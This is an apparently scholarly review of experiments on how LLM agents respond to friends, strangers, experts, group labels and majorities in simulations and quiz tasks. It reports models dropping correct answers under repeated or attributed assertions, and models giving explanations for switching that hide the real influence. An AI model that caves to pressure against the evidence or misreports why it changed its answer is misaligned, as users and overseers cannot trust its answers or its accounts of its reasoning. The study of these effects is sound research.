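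*Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), which simulates a social media platform, takes a similar approach. Under its rule, agents repost and reply more often when a relationship is strong, and mostly just like posts when it is weak. The rule follows a theory of human social networks and may well make the simulation more realistic. But because the rule builds in the effect of closeness, the simulation can't be used to test whether closeness increases engagement.

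Zhang and colleagues found one difference that doesn't follow from the weights, which are the same for good and bad relationships. In 48 simulations, agents brought in 304 newcomers, about 164 of them (54%) in groups that had started on bad terms. The researchers conclude that agents in such groups are more inclined to turn to outsiders. This is plausible, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, even if every newcomer were an independent observation.

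The topic of the news seems to have mattered more. In seven out of eight cases where an agent passed the original news to a newcomer with little change, the group had a stake in the news. The rest concerned public policy, and none involved gossip or the legal case. So in a simulation like the Activity Fair, an agent might tell a friend about a club mainly because the club matters to the agent.

### A lover's opinion of coffee

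*AFSPP* (He and Zhang, 2024) looked at what an agent does after hearing friends' opinions. Its simulated café has three agents, all run with GPT-4. Anty is a student who wants to create computer games. Agnes is his lover and schoolmate, and Qunit, a robot that brews the coffee, is his good friend. Anty can drink coffee, eat, read, watch a film, or work on the computer. Drinking coffee gives him energy for his work, but the program records in his memory that it left him with a "very bitter and dry mouth".

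The researchers added an instruction to the prompts of Agnes and Qunit about what to tell Anty when coffee came up. Two versions of the instruction made factual claims (that polluted water had made the coffee unclean, or that the café had new flavors), and two expressed personal opinions (that the speaker hated coffee, or loved it). The researchers ran each condition ten times for 12 time steps and counted how often Anty decided for and against drinking coffee.

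| What Agnes and Qunit said | Decisions to drink coffee, per run | Decisions not to | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.2 | 3.6 | 47% |
| The coffee is unclean | 2.2 | 5.9 | 27% |
| They hate coffee | 1.6 | 6.4 | 20% |
| There are new flavors | 4.6 | 1.9 | 71% |
| They love coffee | 5.0 | 1.3 | 79% |

Praise raised the share of decisions in favor of coffee by up to 32 percentage points, and criticism lowered it by up to 27. Anty was acting within the simulation, whereas the students in the Activity Fair only told an interviewer which club they preferred.

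He and Zhang also conclude that personal opinions influence an agent more than facts do, though the differences are small. If so, that might be an effect of closeness, because a lover's taste in coffee gives Anty little reason to expect that he will like it himself. Over ten runs, Anty chose coffee in 50 of 63 decisions when his friends loved it and in 46 of 65 when they mentioned new flavors. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four even if all the decisions were independent, and the same is true of the gap between when his friends hated coffee and when they called it unclean.

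The agents also mixed the two kinds of statement. In one example from the runs where Agnes loves coffee, she reminds Anty that they have a new blend to try later, which is much like telling him about a new flavor. Anty later explains that coffee "has become a part of our brainstorming tradition with Agnes". This sounds like a choice made for the relationship, but the model might have produced a similar sentence about a classmate who had invited Anty for coffee, and a stated reason for an action may not be its cause.

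The experiment had no version in which strangers made the same remarks. Anty always heard them from his lover and his friend, so the results show the effect of the remarks and not of the relationships. The researchers also didn't equalize how often he heard about coffee. His own recorded sensations affected his choice at least as much as his friends did. When the program left out the bitter taste, he chose coffee 87% of the time without any encouragement.

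In a second experiment, Agnes did change her relationship with Anty. She treated him gently, quarreled with him, broke up with him or proposed marriage, and he then took personality tests. His score for Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, was 31.7 without any such conversation and between 20.9 and 21.3 after each of the four. The bond with Agnes explains the drop, according to He and Zhang, but a breakup and a proposal seem unlikely to strengthen a bond equally. Giving Anty an occupation, such as carpenter, also lowered his score from 31.7 to between 15.8 and 24.5, without Agnes's involvement. Perhaps almost any added description of who Anty is would have lowered it.

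*From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) varied social conditions one at a time in an experiment where agents played older adults deciding whether to adopt smart technology for their care. The scenarios combined high or low trust, a dense or sparse social network, and the presence or absence of a norm of returning favors. When only trust improved, 83.3% of agents with high socioeconomic status switched from refusing the technology to adopting it, compared with 16.7% of those with low status. A denser network changed none of the low-status agents' decisions. Trust here was a general condition rather than closeness to a particular person, and the agents only stated whether they would adopt the technology. Still, the results suggest that how much a relationship matters can depend largely on the rest of the persona, which is a reason to test closeness with more than one character.

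### Votes in a simulated social network

Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, built a social network of 20,000 agents to imitate a Facebook experiment on voter turnout. Each agent received a demographic profile from US census data and a random position in a real network of Twitter followers. GPT-4.1-Nano then adjusted whom the agent followed and chose one to seven close friends for it.

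These friendships are shallow, because the model chose the friends from short public profiles and an agent's prompt lists them only by number, without any shared history. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave each agent a political stance that included how regularly it voted. During the simulation, GPT-4.1 or one of its two smaller versions generated each agent's behavior, with the more capable models used for agents with more education and more demanding jobs.

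Each time an agent logged in before the election, it saw up to five posts and rated its likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. In the control condition, it saw no further message. The informational message was a banner urging it to vote. The social message added a count of the users who said they were likely to vote, and up to six users the agent followed who planned to vote, listed by number. On election day, the model received the agent's profile, stance and latest rating, and answered 1 if the agent voted or 0 if it did not.

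The researchers repeated the simulation five times in each condition. Average turnout compared with the control condition was as follows:

- no message: the baseline
- informational message: 1.2 percentage points higher
- social message: 5.6 percentage points higher

Shirani and Bayati also ran versions in which only some agents received a message. In these networks, agents who saw the social message were 3.9 points more likely to vote than those who did not. The researchers attribute the remaining 1.7 points to agents influencing one another.

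The paper states that its design can compare four mechanisms: information, the influence of followed users, the influence of close friends, and a general social norm. Three conditions cannot separate all four. The count and the names always appeared together, and the names could belong to close friends or to users the agent merely followed. For example, one agent has four close friends, and its social message lists six users, two of whom are close friends. The results combine all agents regardless of how many close friends their messages named, so they do not separate the influence of close friends from that of followed users.

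The names may not be the main reason for the effect. In the published example, the count is 14,625, or about 73% of all agents, which suggests that voting is normal. The prompt also tells agents that they are more likely to engage with posts by users they follow, and to react in keeping with their "social ties". Agents may respond to others partly because they are following these instructions.

A small change to the social message would make it a test of closeness. The program could show a randomly chosen half of the agents only the names of close friends, and show the rest only the names of other users they follow, keeping the count and the number of names the same. Any difference in turnout would then be due to the label "close friend" or to what the agents already knew about the named users.

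The table compares the five main simulations in this section.

| Simulation | Did the researchers vary closeness? | Was exposure equal? | What did they measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakamoto and colleagues | No, they varied values, and closeness was the result | Same number of messages, different words | Ratings of trust and closeness |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, at four levels | No, conversations differed in length | Talk |
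| Zhang and colleagues | In part: good or bad terms at the start | No, who heard what was an outcome | Talk: messages sent and received |
| He and Zhang, coffee experiment | No, the speakers were always a lover and a friend | No | Simulated action |
| Shirani and Bayati | No, messages mixed close friends and others | No, the social message contained more | Stated intention and simulated vote |

### Close friends in the original Facebook experiment

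The experiment that Shirani and Bayati imitated offers stronger evidence about closeness, though it studied people rather than agents. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned adult US Facebook users to three groups on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million saw a social message, 611,000 saw an informational message, and 613,000 saw no message. Both messages encouraged people to vote, linked to polling places, and showed how many users had reported voting. The social message also showed the faces of up to six friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted.

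The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. The social message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with either of the other groups, while the informational message had no measurable effect. Both messages included the count, so the difference between them measures the effect of showing friends' faces. The simulation's informational message had no count, so the same comparison there can't separate the influence of known users from that of the crowd.

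The direct effect in the simulation, 3.9 points, was also ten times as large as on Facebook. Shirani and Bayati point out that their agents could see the message repeatedly over 30 days and had nothing else to distract them, while Facebook showed its message on a single day.

Bond and colleagues also tested whether the social message influenced the friends of people who received it. They counted the 20% of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook as close, which gave the average user about ten close friends and 139 others. For each close friend who received the message, a user became 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers found no evidence that other friends affected turnout. They estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

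*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found an effect among close friends. Users were about 0.10 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who saw a banner at the top of the page. The study also tested ordinary news feed stories reporting that particular friends had voted, but users whose close friends saw these stories were no more likely to vote.

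Homophily can't explain these effects, because chance determined which friends received the message. But nobody assigned the friendships at random. The researchers identified close friends by how often they interacted, so a close friend had more opportunities to pass on the encouragement, in person as well as online. Bond and colleagues consider it plausible that unobserved face-to-face contact explains at least part of the influence. The experiment therefore does not show that people give more weight to the same words when they come from a close friend.

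In the simulation, indirect effects were less than half as large as direct ones, whereas on Facebook in 2010 they were more than four times as large. An agent's close friends could reach it only through posts, likes, replies and a number in a banner, while people could also meet for lunch or drive to the polls together. The comparison therefore doesn't show that closeness matters less to agents than to people.

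## Is it the relationship that moves the agent, or only the words?

When a friend's remark changes an agent's choice, the agent's prompt contains both the remark and the friendship. An experimenter can separate their effects by keeping the remark but removing its source. For example, if Fatima picks the anime club after Yi praises it, we can put the same praise in Fatima's prompt without Yi's name and see how often she still picks anime. Researchers began to use this kind of control in 2026, mostly with factual questions and speakers who had no relationship to the model. They found that a statement can have a large effect even when it isn't attributed to anyone.

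### Deleting the speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The models have 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The questions were multiple-choice and came from seven datasets covering science, academic subjects, common misconceptions and reasoning puzzles. Each trial had four steps:

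1. The model answered the question. The researchers read off the probability it gave to each option and counted the most probable option as its answer.
2. They picked the wrong option that the model had considered most likely.
3. They inserted six lines into the conversation, all asserting that wrong option.
4. They asked the question again.

The procedure involved no random sampling, so any change between the two answers came from what the researchers had added. Their main measure was the harmful revision rate, the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned:

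HRR = P(second answer wrong | first answer right)

They varied only how the prompt presented the six lines, and compared the results with three controls.

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Six assertions of an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
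| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same sentence from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Chattier remarks from named peers, such as Alice and Bob | 66.8% |
| The same sentence from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Hu and Qu call the 66.5% the speaker-free floor. The expert panel in the last row accounts for only the 12.9 percentage points above it, and the result for the numbered people is below it. Without the floor, a reader might attribute the panel's whole 79.4% to the model's deference to experts.

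Asserting a nonexistent option had little effect, so the models were not just copying any letter they saw. The effect also did not depend on exact repetition, since the models still abandoned 65.9% of their correct answers when the researchers worded each of the six lines differently. When two of the models answered freely, without seeing the answer options, the rate was 75.4%. But the models were unstable in that setting, and abandoned about 49% of their correct answers when only asked to check them. The unattributed statement therefore added about 26 points there, compared with 56 in the main experiment.

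Persuasion may not explain all of the floor. The model switched to a wrong answer 25.7% of the time even when the six unattributed lines asserted the correct answer it had just given. Perhaps the odd block of text suggested that something was wrong with the first answer.

The result for numbered people also varied between models. Compared with naming no speaker, the "Person" label lowered the rate in four models, with the largest drop in Qwen 7B, from 91.8% to 60.9%. It raised the rate in the other two, for example from 68.6% to 77.8% in Llama 8B. So naming a person doesn't reliably strengthen a statement, but we can't conclude that it generally weakens one.

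A label that made a statement look like evidence did strengthen it. In a separate test with two models, Hu and Qu kept the same six assertions and changed only the clause about their source. The models abandoned 97.0% of their correct answers when no source was given, 91.5% when the source was a person, 98.7% when it was an expert and 98.9% when it was a retrieved reference. The rate fell to 52.0% when the prompt called the text an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu conclude that most of the effect is informational influence, meaning that the models treat the statement as evidence and the label changes how much weight they give it.

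Even with the name deleted, the model may still attribute the lines to someone. They are part of a user's message, so it may treat them as the user's opinion or as a hint from whoever wrote the test. Hu and Qu tried to rule this out by presenting the wrong answer as part of a corrupted log file, which is unlikely to be read as anyone's opinion. The rate was 67.7%, about the same as the floor. An implied speaker therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the effect, though a model trained to be helpful may treat anything in its prompt as being there for a reason.

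The researchers also asked the models why they had changed their answers. When the statement was unattributed, the models gave reasons about the question itself in 95.0% of their explanations. When it was attributed to an expert panel, they still did so in 76.4%, even though the panel had affected their answers. An agent's explanation of why it joined a club is therefore a poor guide to whether a friend influenced it.

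None of the speakers in this experiment was a friend. Hu and Qu also tried named individuals (55.1%), students (58.4%) and online participants (63.7%), but a name or an occupation doesn't establish a relationship. The questions also had right answers, and friendship doesn't make a person better at science. Choosing a club is different, because joining a friend's club means spending time together.

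### Friends compared with experts

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compares the influence of friends, experts and other LLMs. The researchers gave four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and morality. They told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer. That answer was right in a randomly chosen half of the cases, so no group was more reliable than another.

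When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models went along with it in 36.5% of cases in reading comprehension, 39.0% in reasoning and 63.9% in moral judgment. With nine other LLMs, the rates were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%, and the rates with nine friends were within about two points of those. Across all group sizes, the difference between friends and LLMs could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.27).

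In a second experiment, models saw one person and one LLM disagree. When a model then changed its original answer, it sided with an expert over the LLM at least 81% of the time, but with a friend only 28% to 40% of the time. The models rarely changed their answers, so these percentages come from a small part of the trials. Still, they provide no evidence that the word "friend" adds influence.

The published prompts introduce the others' answers with "I asked", so the friends seem to be the user's rather than the model's. The experiment also didn't include a version with an unattributed answer, so we don't know whether an answer from friends had more or less influence than the same answer without a source. And since most of the questions were factual, giving friends little weight is reasonable. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026)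 describes a similar pattern in an experiment where models judged the lengths of lines. The models followed a group's wrong answers more often when the prompt called its members scientists or judges than when it called them kids or chatbots.

Another experiment seems to contradict Hu and Qu's result for named people. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person. One table came with a source and the other with the words "No source available". All 13 models favored the table with a source, even when the source was an unknown person or a social media account.

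The difference may come from how the researchers removed the source. Hu and Qu left it out without comment, while Schuster and colleagues drew attention to its absence, which could make the information look suspicious. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* also had to choose between two sources rather than between a statement and their own earlier answer. Hu and Qu's method is probably the better control for a test of closeness.

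### One voice many times, or many voices once

An agent also tends to hear from close friends often, so we need to know what repetition does by itself. Hu and Qu compared a single unattributed line repeated up to six times with the same number of differently named speakers. This smaller experiment used two models and two of the datasets, and its rates are not comparable with those in the main experiment.

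| What the model saw | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Different named speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

One unattributed line changed more answers than six named people who agreed with one another. The number of agreeing voices in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to how much they will move the model. Repeating the unattributed line made it less effective, perhaps because six identical sentences look like a glitch. But the repeated line and the six named people differ in more than repetition, because the repeated line has no speaker. Testing the effect of a repetitive friend would require the same named speaker to say the same thing several times.

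Schuster and colleagues tested something close to this. The models normally trusted a government agency more than a social media account. The researchers then let the social media side have two mentions against the agency's one, in three different ways:

- Two accounts each supplied a copy of the same table. This shifted the models' preference by 33.9 percentage points on average, and all 13 now favored social media.
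- One account supplied the same table twice. The shift was 30.0 points, and again all the models switched sides.
- Two accounts were named as the joint source of a single table. The shift was only 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the agency.

Repeating the text therefore mattered a great deal, even when both copies came from the same source, but adding a second source without repeating the text hardly mattered. In a simulation, a friend could become more persuasive through repetition only if the agent's memory kept the copies, as it would in Smallville but not in the Activity Fair.

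These experiments put all the repetitions into one prompt. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, controlled exposure in a running simulation. Twelve agents with different personas spent six rounds on a small social platform, discussing questions such as whether it should label AI-generated content. In every round, each agent wrote a post, updated its position and voted on other agents' posts. The researchers added hostile accounts that argued for one side, using one account in one condition and four in another.

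From the second round on, every agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones per round, however many hostile accounts there were, so each run had 12 × 5 = 60 hostile impressions. Campaigns with more accounts usually also reach people more often, and this design removes that advantage.

Four accounts did not reliably move the agents further than one. On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), four accounts moved agents 0.057 points further than one in four smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.125) and 0.040 points less in three larger models (−0.113 to 0.035). These intervals are narrow compared with the scale's six-point range, so a large average advantage is unlikely. Usman and Williamson published their plan before seeing the results and used whole runs as the units of analysis, in 112 matched sets. The four accounts wrote their own versions of the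 argument, so the experiment varied the wording as well as the number of sources.

The simulation had no long-term relationships, but its method would be well suited to studying them. The program could show an agent posts from a friend and a stranger equally often. Any remaining difference in their influence could not be due to the agent seeing the friend's posts more often.

### When no answer is right

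If models only use others' statements as evidence, they should pay little attention to them when a question has no right answer. In the experiments by Bito and colleagues, where models voted on whether to display a banana or an apple, several models conformed more when the ballot was public or when the other voters were regular teammates rather than temporary ones. The peers' statements were the same in each pair of conditions, so the statements alone can't explain these differences, however large their effect.

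The sentence about teammates is the nearest any of these experiments comes to describing a close relationship between the model and the speakers. But it combines a shared past with a shared future, and the comparison is with people the model has just met and won't work with again, so a model might react only to the prospect of future dealings. Another test by the same researchers makes this plausible. When the prompt said that the vote would count in the model's performance review, five of the six models conformed more. GPT-5.1, which had hardly reacted to a public ballot, reacted strongly to the review.

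Bito and colleagues also varied how others had treated a speaker earlier. The prompt described two previous meetings, about a meeting time and the color of a wall, in which one participant spoke first, others agreed, and the group adopted the proposal. Four of the six models followed this participant's recommendation of a fruit more often than a recommendation from someone who had not appeared in those meetings.

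This looks like deference to a popular colleague, but it could also be a response to familiarity, since the comparison speaker was new. The language model may also be continuing a pattern, because the history contains several lines in which others agree with the popular speaker. A better comparison would use a speaker who appeared in the same meetings just as often but whose proposals the group rejected.

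A further test removed familiarity by using a new speaker, who wore a shirt in either the popular participant's color or another participant's color. Three models conformed more when the color matched the popular participant's, one conformed less, and two never conformed. If there is an effect, it depends heavily on the model.

The researchers also recorded how the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B changed when the ballot became public and when the peers had inspected the room. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. They take this as a sign that normative and informational conformity work differently inside the model. But two sentences with different meanings should produce different activations anyway, so the comparison would need a baseline, such as two differently worded announcements of a public ballot.

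### Following a majority for no reason

In August 2026, several news outlets reported that up to 1,000 AI agents had come to agree on a meaningless choice without anyone telling them to. The reports were based on a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), describes simulations with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

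Half of the agents started with the opinion "k" and half with "z". The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree. The researchers kept swapping the two letters to cancel out any bias the model had toward one of them. Swapping would not have worked with "yes" and "no", because the models' bias toward "yes" was too strong.

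The probability that an agent chose a given opinion followed a formula that physicists use for magnets:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents who hold opinion k minus the share who hold the other opinion, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the agents hold k, then m = 0.2. With β = 1, the next agent picks k about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the split. With β = 3, it picks k about 77% of the time, and the majority grows.

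For all the agents to agree within a reasonable time, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. In most models β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size beyond which its agents stop reaching agreement. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) puts this limit at around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and at least about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

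The letters k and z have no merits, so the other agents' choices can't be evidence about which is better. Following the majority might therefore reflect normative influence, but a model may also take the list as a hint about what the user wants to hear, or tend to produce whichever letter is most common in its prompt. To test whether the social setting mattered, De Marzo and colleagues gave the models a bare sequence of letters and asked for the most frequent one. With 51 letters and a nearly even split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84% of the time, although it failed to follow majorities even in groups of 20. GPT-4 Turbo, which had a strong tendency to follow the majority, was right only 73.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the social nature of the main prompt caused the behavior they observed.

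The comparison shows that following a majority takes more than being able to detect one. But the control changed the task as well as the setting, because it asked for the most frequent letter instead of the model's own choice. The comparison still lacks a control that lists letters next to meaningless codes, mentions no agents or opinions, and asks the model to pick a letter. If GPT-4 Turbo still picked the more common letter, then majority-following, too, would occur to some extent without any speakers.

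*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) offers a less social explanation for the limits on group size. Its reanalysis found that models recognized a 75% majority at every group size but had more trouble recognizing narrow majorities in longer lists. Under this explanation, large groups fail to agree because their members misread the list. The counting results fit this poorly, since the models counted 501 letters about as well as 51. However, counting on request may differ from noticing a majority while doing something else.

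The main prompt calls the other agents "all your friends". As a check, the researchers tried five prompts, three that mentioned friends and two that mentioned only people. The first two prompts differ in little besides this wording. GPT-4 Turbo followed the majority about equally with all five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved somewhat differently with one of them, and Llama 3 70B very differently with two, but the paper's description doesn't link these differences to the word "friends".

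At least one model gave friends and unspecified people about the same weight when shown the same opinions the same number of times. This is a weak test of friendship, however, because the friends had names like "X7v" and no history with the agent. Everyone on the list was also a friend, so the agent never had to choose between a friend's opinion and a stranger's.

### How much depends on the listener

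All the students in the Activity Fair ran on the same model. When agents run on different models, the listener's model can matter more than the speaker's. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) paired seven open-weight models on three tasks: deciding whether a text was sarcastic, whether its sentiment was positive, and whether the answer to a common-sense question was yes or no. Two models first labeled the same text separately and explained their labels. If they disagreed, the listener saw both labels and explanations and decided again.

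The researchers repeated each step ten times and measured how far the listener's probabilities moved:

shift = P(speaker's label after the exchange) − P(speaker's label before)

If a listener calls a text sarcastic in two of ten attempts alone and in nine of ten after hearing from a speaker who called it sarcastic, the shift is 0.7. The influence score averages the positive shifts, adjusted so that it runs from 0 to 1. The researchers separately scored negative shifts, in which the listener moved away from the speaker's view. These made up about 15% of exchanges on sarcasm and 7% on sentiment.

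Among the four largest models, average influence scores varied more between listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than between speakers (0.10). On sarcasm, Gemma 27B had an average score of 0.89 as a listener, while GPT-OSS 20B had only 0.28. Gemma changed its labels more readily than any other model, even though it had initially been confident in them, giving the same label in all ten attempts for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts.

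The comparison covers only four models, and their explanations may have been fairly similar in quality, which would make the speakers look alike. None of the speakers had a relationship with the listener. But if listeners differ this much, an experiment with a single model could easily find a strong effect of closeness, or none, because of the model it used.

Laustsen and colleagues also tested whether the words or the speaker mattered more. When Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 20B disagreed about sarcasm, the researchers swapped their answers. Each model saw the other's label and explanation presented as its own earlier answer, and its own presented as the other's. Llama's influence score as a listener fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and GPT-OSS's rose from 0.11 to 0.39. The researchers conclude that both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS's text in either role, and that the content of an explanation was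 the main factor. However, they tested only one pair of models on one task.

Influence can also depend on whether the listener sees its own earlier answer. When Qwen 72B saw its earlier answer, Llama 70B had little influence on it, with a score of 0.13. When the researchers removed that answer from the prompt, the score rose to 0.76. In the reverse test, Llama stayed at 0.53. In a simulation, an agent whose program fails to retrieve its earlier preference could therefore look as if a friend had persuaded it.

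### A direct test of closeness

An experiment on closeness should present the same words the same number of times, and vary only whether they come from a friend, a stranger or nobody. For example, in Fatima's persona, Yi is her best friend and Noor is a student she has never spoken to. Her prompt then contains a sentence such as "The anime club has the best meetings", which the program attributes to Yi, to Noor or to nobody. A fourth version leaves the sentence out.

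Fatima's persona mentions both students in every version, because including a best friend in only some versions might change her behavior before anyone speaks. Noor would be the friend and Yi the stranger in half of the trials, in case the model is biased toward one of the names. The sentence would also praise the soccer club in half of the trials.

Let p<sub>0</sub> be the share of trials in which Fatima picks the praised club without the sentence, and let p<sub>A</sub>, p<sub>S</sub> and p<sub>F</sub> be the shares when the speaker is absent, a stranger or a friend. The friend's total effect then has three parts:

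p<sub>F</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> = (p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) + (p<sub>S</sub> − p<sub>A</sub>) + (p<sub>F</sub> − p<sub>S</sub>)

The first part is the effect of the words, the second is the effect of having a speaker at all, and the third is the effect of closeness. The table shows possible results, with invented numbers.

| No sentence | No speaker | Stranger | Friend | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
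| 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% | The words explain the whole shift |
| 20% | 60% | 45% | 45% | A named speaker weakens the words, and closeness makes no difference |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% | Any speaker adds influence, close or not |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | Closeness adds as much as the words |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 60% | The model discounts strangers, but a friend adds nothing to the bare words |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | A friend has less influence than a stranger |

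The fifth row shows why the version without a speaker is necessary. The friend's sentence had the same effect on Fatima as an anonymous one would have had. Someone who compared only the friend with the stranger would find a difference of 20 points and might conclude that the friend had persuaded her.

Varying the number of hearings as well makes the design factorial, with each of the three speaker versions giving the sentence either once or three times. If the friend sways more answers than the stranger by the same margin in both cases, closeness and repetition work separately. If three hearings from a stranger have the same effect as one from a friend, much of what looks like closeness in a free simulation could come from agents talking to their friends more. If the friend's lead disappears after three hearings, the first thing to check is whether nearly every answer already favors the praised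 club. The sentence should be weak enough to leave room for a difference, and a bare assertion that changes 90% of answers is too strong.

To help show why a friend matters, the prompt could vary a third factor by saying either that Yi and Noor will both learn of Fatima's choice or that it will stay secret. If the friend's lead appears only when they will learn of it, that would resemble normative influence. If the lead persists in secret, the model may be treating a friend's opinion as better evidence, or Fatima's persona may make her want to be where Yi is. A question with a right answer would help separate these two explanations, since wanting company is no reason to change an answer in arithmetic. The same design would work for group membership if we replaced "best friend" with "member of your group".

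Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% with 80% power requires about 388 independent observations per version, by the formula used above for the Activity Fair. Each observation needs only one short prompt, not a whole simulation. The observations should come from many personas, clubs and sentences rather than from copies of one prompt, with every version tried on each. The test should also use several models and report them separately, because listeners differ so much.

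This design can't fully test some of the most persuasive things a friend can say. "I'm joining, come with me" makes no sense without a speaker, so we could compare it only between a friend and a stranger. The design also bypasses the agent's memory, so a follow-up could store the sentence there instead and test whether the friend's advantage grows.

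## Do agents follow their own group and partners with a good record?

Friends often belong to the same groups as we do, and we know from experience how much to trust what they say. Either fact could make a friend's remark influential even if the friendship itself made no difference. Researchers have tested both influences on LLMs, mostly with quiz questions. Group labels and a partner's past answers affect what the models say, but often by more or less than they should.

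### Psychologists and historians

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) modeled their experiment on two studies of people. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had participants match lines by length, the same kind of task that Deutsch and Gerard used. Several other people, who were working for Asch, answered first, and on some trials they all named the same, obviously wrong line. Participants went along with them on about 32% of those trials. When one of the others gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

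Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) repeated the task with psychology students in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*. According to InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, a summary for students, they introduced three confederates as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history. All three confederates gave the same wrong answer on nine trials. Some participants answered aloud, while others wrote their answers privately.

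| Participants answered | With psychology students | With ancient history students |
|---|---|---|
| Aloud | Conformed on 5.23 of 9 trials (58%) | 0.75 of 9 (8%) |
| Privately | 3.00 of 9 (33%) | 2.33 of 9 (26%) |

The difference was very large when the others could hear the answer, but small enough to be due to chance when the answer was private. Since historians are presumably no worse at judging lines than psychologists, this suggests that much of the effect was normative influence. In *Group Size and Conformity*, Rod Bond also expects normative influence to be stronger when people answer publicly and face to face.

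The average conformity rate across the four conditions in the table was 32%, the same as in Asch's experiment. Soffer and colleagues treat this average as the rate without group labels, but they had no unlabeled condition. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between 58% and 8% came from following the in-group and how much from resisting the out-group.

### Blue and green

The experiment with LLMs did include an unlabeled condition. Soffer and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks were a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, four sets of science questions and four sets of harder problems, mostly logic puzzles.

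Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked the question again in a fresh prompt that listed the answers of seven other participants. All seven had picked the same wrong option, and none gave a reason. The model had to reply with a single letter. The measure was

conformity rate = trials in which the model adopted the seven participants' answer / all trials on questions it had answered correctly alone

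The researchers created groups by adding a short statement of the model's own membership to the prompt and a label to each participant. One kind of label assigned the model to Group Blue and the other participants to Group Blue or Group Green, without explanation. A second distinguished AI assistants from humans, and a third distinguished the model's own family from GPT models. Without labels, the average conformity rate was 13.3%.

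| Labels | All seven from the in-group | All seven from the out-group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The average gap between in-group and out-group is 9 percentage points, and more than half of it comes from agents discounting the out-group. Comparing only the two labeled conditions might have made the whole gap look like loyalty.

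Group color had the largest effect of any label, although it gives no information about who knows more science. A model in Group Blue followed seven wrong answers about four times as often when they came from Blue as when they came from Green. Swapping the colors gave nearly the same results.

Human participants were the only out-group that the models followed about as often as they followed unlabeled participants. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to defer to people. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models assume unlabeled participants in a study are human, so the "human" label adds no information.

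Group membership affected the models less than it affected the students who answered aloud. The models' rates with in-group and out-group majorities differed by a factor of about 2, while the students' rates differed by a factor of 7. The statistical tests treat the 12 models as independent, although they come from only three families and some are different sizes of the same model. The unlabeled condition still attributed the answers to numbered participants, so we do not know how often these models would have adopted the same wrong answers if no speaker had been named.

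### One agent who disagrees

An ally who gives the right answer helps people resist a wrong majority. To test this with LLMs, Soffer and colleagues had the fourth of the seven participants give the right answer. Without group labels, average conformity rose only slightly, from 13.3% to 14.1%. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. The small and medium models mostly gave up the wrong answer only when its supporters were close to being outnumbered.

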